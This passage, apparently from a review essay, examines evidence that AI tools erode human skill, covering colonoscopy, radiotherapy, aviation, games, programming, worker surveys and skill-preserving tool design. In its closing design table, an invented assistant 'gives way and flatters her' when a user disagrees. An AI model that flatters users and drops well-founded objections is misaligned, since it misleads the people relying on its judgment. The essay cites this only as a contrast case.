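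*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, p = 0.0089). If the decline is real, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors found no adenoma where they would previously have found one.

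With the AI, the doctors did not find adenomas in significantly more patients than they had before its introduction. So their unaided performance fell without a clear gain in assisted performance to offset it.

### The case against the Polish result

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the objections that other doctors have published, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Age and sex both affect it. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, reports that in the Polish data the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women.

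Even so, a change in patients' ages is an unlikely explanation. About half the patients were 60 or over, and by a rough calculation that share would have had to drop to about a quarter to explain the whole fall in detection. Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for age and sex in a regression, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was introduced. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, another review, says that detection fell despite patient and procedural factors that would normally raise it. The objection now applies only to differences that the regression did not account for.

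The critics also point out that Budzyń and colleagues did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. Doctors who hurry find less, so if they had started to hurry on the days without AI, they might have been putting in less effort without having lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues seem to lean towards this explanation, since they suggest that constant use of AI can make people "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Liu and colleagues' experiments with fractions also left it unclear whether people couldn't do the problems or didn't try. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but the remedy depends on it, because a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may need only a reminder, while one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs retraining.

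Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which critics find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The result for advanced growths is weak evidence against skill loss because these growths are less common. If doctors found one in 5 percent of patients, for example, researchers would need almost 7,000 colonoscopies in each period for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 4 percent. The Polish study had fewer than 800 in each. The number of adenomas is harder to reconcile with skill loss, because a doctor who overlooks adenomas should find fewer in total. However, a few patients with many adenomas can make that average unstable, so researchers may have missed a real fall.

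With only 19 doctors, a few bad months for some of them could also have lowered the average. Budzyń and his co-author Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on the medical site The Hospitalist, that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, which makes this explanation less likely. More seriously, the study did not compare these centres with others that went without AI over the same months. If detection had also fallen there, the cause would have been something other than AI.

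Some doctors accept the fall but disagree about what it means. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter printed under the same title as the study. They suggest that a doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. That would be a sensible division of labour when the AI is in use, but would leave nobody watching closely for polyps when it isn't. Van de Sande and colleagues agree that reallocation becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to maintain the skills doctors need without the tool.

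In the same exchange of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that the doctors were waiting for the AI's boxes instead of searching. That habit could explain the Polish result if it persists when doctors work without AI, but the eye-tracking study doesn't show that it does.

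Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating. Their reply to the letters also raises the possibility that trials overstate the benefit of AI because doctors who are used to it perform worse without it. Randomised trials have consistently found that AI raises adenoma detection, as *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports, while many observational studies have found no benefit. Suppose a group of doctors find adenomas in 28 percent of patients before they use AI and in 28 percent with it, but in only 22 percent without it once they are used to having it. A trial that began at that point would measure a gain of six points from AI, although patients would be no better off than before it arrived. Nobody has shown that this happened in the trials, but researchers who don't know how well people worked before AI can mistake dependence on it for a benefit.

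### Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did measure this. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This rate correlates with the adenoma detection rate and can be measured without examining tissue in a laboratory.

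| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not significantly higher than before | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After allowing for differences between the doctors, the researchers found that the less experienced ones did better with the AI and lost nearly all of that improvement without it. Neither group ended significantly better or worse than it had started, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither a loss of skill nor a gain.

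This result conflicts with the Polish one less than it seems to, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the last phase came an average of about four months after the phase with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would mean the Polish doctors had picked up a bad habit without losing their ability.

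The difference between the two studies could also be due to chance. A rough comparison of the changes among the Polish doctors and the experienced Norwegian doctors gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the studies don't clearly contradict each other even if we ignore the difference in timing. The Norwegian data make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely for experienced doctors, but a fall from 28 to about 23 percent would still be just within the margin of error.

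There is some evidence that doctors do not get worse while they are still using AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI came into use. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, people also get better over three years for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

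The same problem affects the less experienced Norwegians, and it matters more for them. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage of their careers may still be improving with practice. They ended where they began, so if they would have improved without AI, the AI kept them from learning. Only a comparison group of trainees who had never used it could settle this. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to judge any of the three.

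Perhaps the experienced Norwegians kept their skill because they never relied on the AI. They found no more with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that experienced doctors may be averse to using such a tool. This would fit the models in which people lose skill only to the extent that they delegate.

### A year of planning radiotherapy

Detection rates suggest that something changed in the Polish clinics, but they can't show how. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year observing and interviewing staff who treat cancer with radiation at a North American hospital system. Their 42 participants included 15 doctors, 12 physicists and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who work out how to aim the radiation so that it destroys the tumour and spares healthy organs. The hospital system had just adopted a commercial AI tool,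 which the researchers call RadPlan, to draft these treatment plans for staff to review and adjust.

Planning became 15 percent faster, and the plans improved slightly. A hospital administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

One dosimetrist used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand before choosing, but after seeing RadPlan's version she often stopped at one or two. A senior doctor said he used to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan, and that this happened less often after months with RadPlan. The researchers took their term "intuition rust" from his remark, "My intuition is rusting". Staff remained more careful with unusual cases, and one senior doctor ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff, however, sometimes trusted the system even in complex cases.

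These observations fit the account that people stop practising because the tool's answer is good enough, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone lost skill. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand, but the researchers report no timings from a year earlier. In one workshop, the researchers ran what they call an informal exercise, asking a couple of staff to make a plan without AI. The staff finished it but took longer than they used to.

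One dosimetrist said that without RadPlan she would struggle to keep up with her caseload. That could be true even if she were as skilled as ever, because faster planning had let the hospital treat more patients, and she may now have more work than she could ever have done by hand. Either way, she is less able to do her job without the tool, which is a loss of sovereignty that testing her unaided on a single plan would not reveal.

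The researchers also changed what they were studying. After staff raised concerns, the researchers added a feature showing who had made each earlier decision and why, and held five workshops where people discussed how their work was changing. Talk of declining skills may have spread in those workshops. But some staff had noticed the problem early enough to act on it. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee.

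### When the software is gone

Researchers had a rare chance to see what remains of a skill after a much longer time when an accounting firm withdrew software its accountants had used for more than a decade. The software, which did not involve AI, managed fixed assets, the long-lasting things a company owns, such as buildings and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over the years of its use, so a machine that costs $50,000 and lasts ten years might count as an expense of $5,000 a year, with adjustments if the company sells it early.

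A 2018 study of the case by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, Lenharo reports. While the software ran, they had remained responsible for work they could no longer do themselves, and they had little occasion to find that out.

This case is stronger evidence than the radiotherapy workshop because the firm took the tool away and staff had to do the work without it. But there is no measurement of their skill from before the software arrived. Some staff may never have done much of the work by hand, in which case they had little skill to lose. Either way, the case shows that a firm can produce accounts for years without knowing whether its staff have the skill, as some of the models predicted.

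Losing a tool doesn't always reveal a loss of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that when the AI assistant in the customer-support study broke down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Because outages are unplanned, they come fairly close to a random test. The agents had also had more time on the job by then, which may explain part of the gain, and a faster chat isn't necessarily a better one. But this is some evidence that the agents had learned from the AI, which Crowston and Bolici's classification of the job as deskilled left open.

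The results may differ because the support assistant suggested replies that the agent had to read and could remember, while the accounting software took over the whole calculation. Ines would learn much more from an AI that showed her a cash-flow table line by line than from one that returned only a credit rating.

However, even a tool that only gives advice may slow people's learning. Yao cites a study by Sundaresan and Güler (2025), in which hospital emergency departments that adopted an algorithm for recommending decisions had flatter learning curves. Yao also cites Matt Beane's 2019 research on robotic surgery, in which trainees got less practice because the expert surgeon could control the procedure from a console and needed less help. The trainees hadn't delegated any work to the robot themselves, so a hospital that checked only how much they relied on machines would have missed the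 cause.

### What pilots forget and what they keep

Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer than hospitals. An autopilot can fly most of a normal flight precisely, but the crew must take over if it fails, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge.

In a 2014 study of which flying skills fade, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, in routine flights and in ones where something went wrong. The researchers graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, or recognising that an instrument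 had failed.

Margondai and colleagues treat this pattern, in which manual skill persists while judgment fades, as the best-established model of how AI may affect other professions. If other professions follow it, testing people on the visible part of their job could give false reassurance. A pilot can hold the aircraft steady after losing track of where it is going, and Ines might still build a neat cash-flow table after she had stopped asking whether the figures made sense.

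Pilots' manual skills may have declined too, though. In their reply to the letters about colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened these skills. Casner and colleagues found them mostly intact, but they controlled only how much automation each pilot used in the simulator, not how much he had used over his career. They also had no test of the same pilots from before they came to rely on automation. Their finding therefore shows that the pilots flew acceptably, but the pilots could once have flown better.

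Regulators have mainly responded by asking for practice. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path covers both hand flying and monitoring the automation. US rules also require airline pilots to practise some manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including flying without a reliable speed reading. If Casner and colleagues are right, the kind of practice matters, because a pilot who flies an approach by hand with the map display on practises manual control, which lasts best, but gets little practice at keeping track of the aircraft's position, which fades.

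### Players who study with AI and compete without it

AI has been better than people at chess and Go for years, so a player who followed its advice during a game would beat any human opponent. Players may study with AI but have to compete without it, so their results show how well they play unaided.

In 2016 DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and professionals soon began to study with similar programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves made since 1950. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then rose after AI surpassed human players. Professionals also departed more often from earlier players' moves.

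These expert players improved over several years, the opposite of what happened in the Polish clinics. But strong programs became available to everyone at about the same time, so the researchers couldn't compare professionals with and without them. Some of the gain may also come from memorising the openings that programs recommend, which improves a player's moves but not necessarily her judgment in unfamiliar positions.

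Yao cites a similar result from chess, where Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Lower-rated players gained most, and players at world-champion level gained nothing. A coding assistant can do the programmer's work, but Yao notes that a chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find her own moves.

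Competitive programming allows a test of that difference. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and enter rated contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users can get help from AI in practice and, since nobody supervises them, in the contests too. Some also reached the finals of two international competitions held under supervision and without AI, one for university teams and one for school students.

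Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Someone who submits programs written by AI will tend to solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into a score.

Among users who had not reached either competition, ratings rose about 18 points less for each additional standard deviation in score, compared with an average gain of 300. There was no clear relationship among users who had. Among university finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern did slightly better without AI. Their teams solved about 0.16 more problems for each additional standard deviation of shift, compared with an average of 4.8.

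Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better. Both groups hand in programs that work, but the qualifying rounds, where AI is forbidden, then remove most of the first group. This fits the experiments, in which people who asked an AI for explanations did well afterwards and those who asked it for answers did badly.

The evidence for it is thin, however. The change in how people practised didn't coincide with the release of the AI tools. When Yao compared users at the same stage of their careers, those who had started just before the release practised much like those who had started just after. The score may therefore partly reflect habits unrelated to AI. The result for university finalists rests on 67 people who had started in the AI era. The difference between the two groups on Codeforces could almost disappear, depending on why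 some users stopped practising.

Even if Yao is right about the two kinds of user, the data fit two explanations of how the competitions could have separated them. The competitions may only select people who would have practised properly anyway, or people may practise properly because they know they will have to compete without AI. In the first case a supervised test shows an employer who has the skill, but it helps people acquire that skill only in the second.

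## What workers report losing and want to keep

Few employers test their staff without AI, as a supervised contest does, so researchers often ask workers instead. Suppose a researcher asks Ines whether she has become worse at building cash-flow tables, and whether she minds. She could easily be wrong about her performance, which she may never have checked, but she knows better than anyone whether she minds. Surveys are therefore weak evidence that people have lost a skill but fairly direct evidence of what they value, and a single question often mixes the two.

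### Less thinking, by their own account

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI for work at least once a week. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and paid each £10 to describe three tasks done with AI. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on questions such as "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?"

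People reported thinking critically in 59 percent of the 936 usable examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with roughly half the odds of thinking critically. Halving the odds would, for example, lower the rate from 60 percent to about 43 percent. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task without AI was associated with about 30 percent higher odds. People's general trust in AI had no detectable association with critical thinking once the researchers had controlled for confidence on the particular task.

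This result follows partly from how Lee and colleagues described critical thinking to participants. Their examples included checking the tone of an AI-written email and verifying AI-written code. Someone who expects the AI to get a task right has less reason to check its work, and may be right not to. In 55 of the 319 responses, people said they hadn't thought critically about a task because it was trivial.

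Lee and colleagues also asked whether AI had changed the effort of six kinds of thinking. People said recalling facts took less effort with AI in 72 percent of the examples where it was relevant. For evaluating the work, they reported less effort in 55 percent of examples and more in 16 percent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that less effort may mean the AI supported people's thinking or that people handed the thinking over to it. The study did not test people's abilities, so these answers don't show whether anyone had become less able.

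Six of the seven researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants for office work. Microsoft's *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* presents the survey alongside three prototype tools meant to support thinking, so the company has some interest in showing a problem that better tools could solve. But a report that people think less when they trust an AI is not good advertising for AI assistants.

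### What a worried worker is worried about

IBM (2026), with the research firm Oxford Economics, surveyed 8,800 full-time employees in 28 countries between April and June 2026. Sixty percent worried about skill erosion. Three in four of those worried employees (45 percent of everyone surveyed) said that AI had already begun to erode at least some of their skills, most often critical thinking.

With so many respondents, the sampling error on the 60 percent is only about one point. The wording of the questions matters much more, and IBM's announcement doesn't quote them. People Matters, a human-resources news site, explains that IBM uses "skills erosion" to mean deskilling, or losing a skill, not lacking a new one. If the questionnaire didn't make this clear, some respondents may have been worried about their skills going out of date instead.

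People who worry about losing a skill both think they might lose it and mind losing it. If Ines knew after ten years of tables that her skill was fading but didn't worry, she would be missing from both of IBM's figures. The figures also don't show why people mind. They may fear for their jobs, the quality of their work or the ability itself.

IBM sells AI software and advice on adopting it, and its announcement recommends that companies redesign work around people and technology. Findings about eroding skills help IBM sell that advice, so it would be useful to see the exact question behind the 60 percent figure, though IBM's interest isn't a reason to dismiss the figure.

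The same applies to the US health-care survey that Lenharo reports, published in June 2026, in which 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Lenharo gives no sample size, sponsor or question wording. If the question used the word "over-reliance", it invited agreement, because the word implies that people rely on AI too much. The gap between the professions may also be due to chance. If each group had 200 people, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

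The physicians may be right to worry, given that unaided detection fell among the Polish endoscopists. But their worry isn't separate evidence of that fall, since some may be worried because they read about it.

### Confidence and ability

If Paul's manager praises the reports he writes with AI every week, Paul will probably come to think of himself as a good analyst, even if he has learned little from writing them. Mehta, in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Tools on Design Thinking and Skills*, describes the same pattern among designers. Clients and colleagues like the polished result however little the designers contributed, so the designers feel capable and see no reason to practise. Mehta, who works at a technology company, concludes that self-reported competence is a poor measure of skill. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measured result, but it explains how people's confidence could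 rise while their unaided performance falls.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a study with no outside funding, compared people's confidence in their answers with their accuracy. It surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology in three rounds of 21, 36 and 23 people over about six months. Participants worked on four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to finding the best plan under several constraints, and could use ChatGPT. Accuracy fell from 95 percent on the easiest problem to 48 percent on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed they had the correct answer was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who did.

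That gap is less certain than it looks. Only people who had used ChatGPT said whether they believed the answer, while the accuracy figure may cover everyone. The numbers are also small, as 48 percent of 23 people is 11. And because people overrated answers they had reached with the AI's help, the gap doesn't show what they could have done alone.

Two of the trials described earlier asked people to rate themselves and also tested them without AI. Neither found that confidence rose as ability fell. Shen and Tamkin's programmers rated themselves fairly accurately, and Contractor and Reyes's students improved but didn't reflect this in their self-ratings. But the sessions were short, and the participants hadn't received a year of praise for their assisted work, so Mehta's account remains plausible for people in Paul's position.

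Workers could also report losing a skill they still have. After months of watching an AI finish plans in minutes, a worker may start to feel that her own normal pace is slow. Lee and colleagues asked people how confident they were that they could do each task without AI. If researchers added a short unaided task to a survey like that, they could see whose self-assessments were accurate.

### Which tasks people would hand over

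For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations what they would like AI to do, covering 844 computer-based tasks. They ran the survey between January and May 2025 and recruited people through Prolific, LinkedIn and Upwork, a website for freelancers. The researchers were at Stanford and had US government grants, so they had less commercial stake than Microsoft or IBM.

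Workers rated only tasks they knew. They first talked about their work in a short recorded interview, and considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether losing it would threaten their job. They then imagined that an AI could do the whole task and answered "how much do you want it to do it for you?" from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

The average answer was above 3, which Shao and colleagues call a positive attitude, for 46 percent of the tasks. But 3 means "moderately", so workers were still fairly willing to hand over a task that averaged just below it. The average was 2 ("slightly") or lower for only 6 percent of tasks, and 4 ("a lot") or higher for only 7 percent. Most averages fell in between, which could mean that most workers were lukewarm or that they disagreed. Tasks had at most about eight ratings each on average, so the figure for any single task is imprecise.

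When workers wanted automation at least moderately, their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69 percent of responses). Workers wanted automation somewhat less for tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and for tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17 percent of tasks had an average rating above 3 for wanting automation. One participant in that field said, "I create my design by myself," but was happy to use AI for research.

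These answers are good evidence that some people want to keep doing certain tasks even if an AI could do them. The question comes close to the test case of an AI that is always available and always better, but it only supposes that the AI can do the task, not that it does it better. Many workers clearly had unreliable systems in mind. In the interviews, 28 percent expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI. Of those, 45 percent distrusted its accuracy or ability, and another 16 percent felt it lacked human qualities. Some in this last group spoke of losing creative control or wanting to keep a say in decisions.

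Wanting to keep a task is also different from wanting to keep the skill. Ines might gladly hand over every table and still want to be able to build one. Shao and colleagues prompted people to think about enjoyment and job security but not about skill, so their results can't show how many workers would give up a task but want to keep the skill.

### The Human Agency Scale

Shao and colleagues also devised the Human Agency Scale, which rates how much human involvement a task needs. At H1 the AI does the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input to perform best. At H3 the person and the AI work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the AI can't complete the task without human input, and at H5 it needs a person's involvement throughout.

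H3 was the most common level among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate what was feasible. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 percent of tasks, the same level for 27 percent, and a lower level for about 26 percent. The experts put 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers.

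Shao and colleagues conclude that workers generally prefer more human agency than experts think necessary. Their question doesn't quite support this, because it was about how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much workers wanted. A worker who thinks AI builds perfect tables has to answer H1 (AI does the task alone), even if she would love to keep building them. Another might answer H3 (equal partnership) because he assumes that somebody has to check the work. The workers may have known their tasks better than the experts did, or known less about AI, and either would produce the same gap even if no worker wanted more involvement.

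The levels describe what it takes to get the task done, so a worker who would accept a slightly worse report so that she could write it herself has no level that fits her preference. The scale therefore measures how much human involvement helps complete the task. The simpler question about what people want the AI to do is better evidence of their preferences.

### How much people would give up

None of the survey questions described here asked people whether they would give up speed or quality to keep a skill. Many workers evidently want to save time and also worry about their skills, but their answers don't show which matters more to them.

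Lee and colleagues' survey offers indirect evidence. When people explained in their own words why they had thought critically, 116 of the 319 mentioned avoiding a bad outcome, 74 mentioned the quality of the work, and only 13 mentioned developing their skills. One of the 13 had asked ChatGPT to fix some code and made sure to understand the solution so they could manage alone next time. The other 306 may also care about their skills, and some may be unable to act on it. Forty-four people said they lacked the time to think critically, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. So how people use AI at work doesn't reliably show what they would prefer.

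A better question would include the time analysts give up by doing the work themselves. Researchers could tell analysts that the AI takes one hour to write a report, that they would take five, and that the quality is the same, then ask how many of the next ten reports they would write themselves. They could ask again with the AI's reports better than the analysts' own, and once more with a guarantee that the AI would always be available on the same terms. Anyone who still chose to write some reports would probably value the skill, or the work itself, apart from the output. If the analysts also said how much pay they would give up to write them, researchers could begin to estimate ω, the private value of skill that Caosun and Aral left unmeasured. An employer who offered analysts this choice for real would learn more, because they give up nothing when they answer a hypothetical question.

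### What a preference can settle

Workers' preferences bear directly on their sovereignty. If Ines wants to keep her tables and the fund automates them anyway, it overrides her, regardless of what happens to the output or which skills matter. The average answer of eight other analysts is a poor guide to what Ines wants. An employer can use a survey to predict where workers will object, but it can't replace asking the people concerned.

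Workers also need to be able to act on what they want, but some apparently have to answer for AI output that they don't feel free to reject. According to IBM, 43 percent of employees say they get the blame when something goes wrong with AI. Of the 1,500 heads of human resources IBM surveyed, 41 percent believe employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding the AI. Where the head of human resources at least shares responsibility for which decisions stay with people, 76 percent of employees feel safe questioning or overriding it, compared with 43 percent where human resources only advises. These two groups of companies may differ in other ways, so the shared responsibility may not be the cause.

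Wanting to keep a skill doesn't show that the skill is worth keeping. An accountant may be attached to long division only because he has always done it. And if everyone were content to let their judgment decline, Ferdman would still count that as a loss.

Someone could reply that a good life means getting what you would want on reflection. On that view, Ines's settled wish to keep a skill does make it worth keeping, at least for her, provided the wish is informed. If she hands over her tables because she believes she could take them back whenever she liked, she is relying on an estimate of her unaided ability that she may never have tested.

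## Skill and autonomy as design goals for AI tools

Ines can act on an informed wish to keep a skill only if her tools leave her some of the work, and their designers partly decide whether they do. Some designers have made the user's own ability an explicit goal since long before generative AI. To be useful, such a goal must specify what the tool should protect, how to check whether it has done so, and how much output to give up for it. Most proposals are clear about what to protect but vague about how much output to give up.

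### Tools that people direct

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, asked in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) how people could use tools without ending up serving them. He counted schools and hospitals as tools, along with machines. He called a tool "convivial" if anyone can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose of their own, and if its existence obliges nobody to use it. The telephone meets this definition because callers can say what they like to whomever they like. Cars no longer meet it once a city has spread out so far that people can't get around on foot. Illich called this a "radical monopoly" because driving itself, rather than one make of car, has become dominant and displaced walking.

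A designer who follows Illich would judge a tool partly by what happens to people who don't use it. Paul's AI is easy to use and serves almost any purpose he gives it. But if the fund sets its deadlines by the speed of the AI, an analyst who prefers to work by hand can't keep up, and no change to the software would fix that. Illich wanted societies to put political limits on the power of their tools, and he accepted that those societies would produce less.

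Illich cared less about skill. He considered a tool more convivial if it needed no training, so an AI that lets a beginner write a credit report does well on that condition. In *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, the researcher Matuschak draws another idea from Illich, that people who understand their tools can shape their surroundings by their own values. Matuschak doubts that a small "preserve" of knowledge would be enough to keep people autonomous, because someone who studied only the Great Books would have given up any say in technical matters, where power increasingly lies.

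In the early 1980s, Scandinavian newspapers were replacing typesetting and paste-up with computers. Union projects in the 1970s had helped workers bargain over new systems, but the makers of the systems on the market had already decided how the work would be done, which left little to bargain over. So in 1981 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Sweden and Denmark started a project called UTOPIA to design their own. Typographers laid out pages on mock-ups made of plywood, paper and slides before anyone had written the software. If a typographer couldn't use the mock-up to do something she knew how to do by hand, the design needed changing.

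The project aimed for both good work and good newspapers. Its members didn't expect to sacrifice one for the other, because they believed that skilled typographers made better pages. A Stockholm newspaper tried a system that drew on the project, but the system never succeeded commercially. Desktop publishing soon let people outside the trade lay out pages, so building a tool around the trade wasn't enough to save it.

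Mike Cooley, an engineer and union leader at Lucas Aerospace in Britain, made a similar case in *Architect or Bee?* (1980). The title comes from Marx's remark that even a bad architect differs from the best bee because he plans the structure in his mind before building it. Cooley wanted computer-controlled machines to leave this planning to machinists, whereas Taylor had taken it away from lathe operators. Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester who shared Cooley's view, led work on a lathe that its operator would program on the shop floor. Cooley also thought that skilled workers' knowledge improved the product, so neither he nor the UTOPIA project had to decide how much output to give up to preserve a skill. Designers have to decide this when an AI does the job better than the skilled worker.

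The idea of designing with the workers has lasted. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) urge developers to involve users at every stage, and they list over-reliance and deskilling among the questions designers have to answer. They also acknowledge that most users have little influence over how companies build these models. The method suits specialised tools, such as the hospital's radiotherapy planning software, better than general chatbots, whose users lack the shared trade that let UTOPIA's typographers agree on what a good page needed.

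### What is left when the tool is gone

David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, sorts tools for thinking by how they affect what people can do without them. People who have practised on an abacus can often calculate in their heads by picturing the beads, so they are better at mental arithmetic than before they learned the abacus. Krakauer calls such tools "complementary", and calls tools "competitive" if they leave people less able without them, as calculators and satellite navigation can.

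This gives designers the same test the experiments used, though a simple before-and-after comparison would miss never-skilling. After a year with the AI, Paul may know slightly more about credit than he did on his first day. The AI would then count as complementary, even if a colleague who worked by hand learned ten times as much.

Labels such as "complementary" also fit ways of using a tool better than they fit the tool itself. People learned to write cover letters from AI-written ones, but programmers learned little from AI-written code about the library they were using. A designer can therefore call a chatbot complementary only for a particular kind of user and task.

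Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive cognitive artifacts also doesn't establish how much output quality to give up to preserve skill. An abacus improves its user's answers now and her skill later, so it involves no such tradeoff. An ambulance driver has good reason to follow satellite navigation even if it erodes her sense of direction, and classifying it as competitive doesn't settle what her employer should do about that.

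### Which part of the work to leave

In "AI Should Challenge, Not Obey" (2024), Advait Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher who co-wrote the survey on critical thinking, proposed that AI should instead act as a "provocateur". Ines would write the report herself, and the AI would point out where her argument is weak, what she has assumed and what else might explain the figures. This is meant to protect her critical thinking. Responding would take her time, but Sarkar hopes that better decisions will make up for it.

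A better report wouldn't prove that this had worked. Ines might learn to hand in a rough draft and wait for the AI's objections, so that it replaces her checking instead of her writing. To find out, the designer would have to give her someone else's report to check without the AI and count the faults she finds. The AI's challenges can also be wrong and lead her to abandon a sound conclusion. If the AI were always right, she would get the best report by accepting every objection, so the only reason to phrase its answers as questions would be to teach her.

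Richardson and colleagues claim that intelligence lies in the process of attempting, failing and revising. From this they derive "process-preserving design", the principle that designers should ask which parts of an activity to leave to the person, rather than how much help or friction to provide. The parts to choose from are their seven features of process. The table applies these features to Ines's work, with invented examples.

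| Part of the process | An assistant that leaves it to Ines | An assistant that takes it over |
|---|---|---|
| Trying and revising | Asks what happens to her table if freight rates fall | Supplies the finished table |
| Returning to the work over time | Brings up the open points again the next morning | Completes the report in one step |
| Dealing with uncertainty | Points out that the accounts don't explain the sale of a ship | Picks an explanation and states it confidently |
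| Working with the material | Takes her to the right page of the accounts | Reads the accounts for her |
| Framing the problem | Lets her decide what counts as being able to repay | Chooses a standard ratio |
| Answering to others | Keeps to a well-founded objection when she disagrees | Gives way and flatters her |
| Forming judgment | Leaves the doubtful cases to her | Settles the doubtful cases |

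This is more precise than asking for friction in general. A tool that made Ines wait thirty seconds for a finished table would add friction but leave her nothing to do. An assistant that followed every row would leave her most of the job, and one that spread the work over several days would miss the fund's deadline. Richardson and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who are still learning a skill, like Paul, and they don't say which rows an expert can safely give up.

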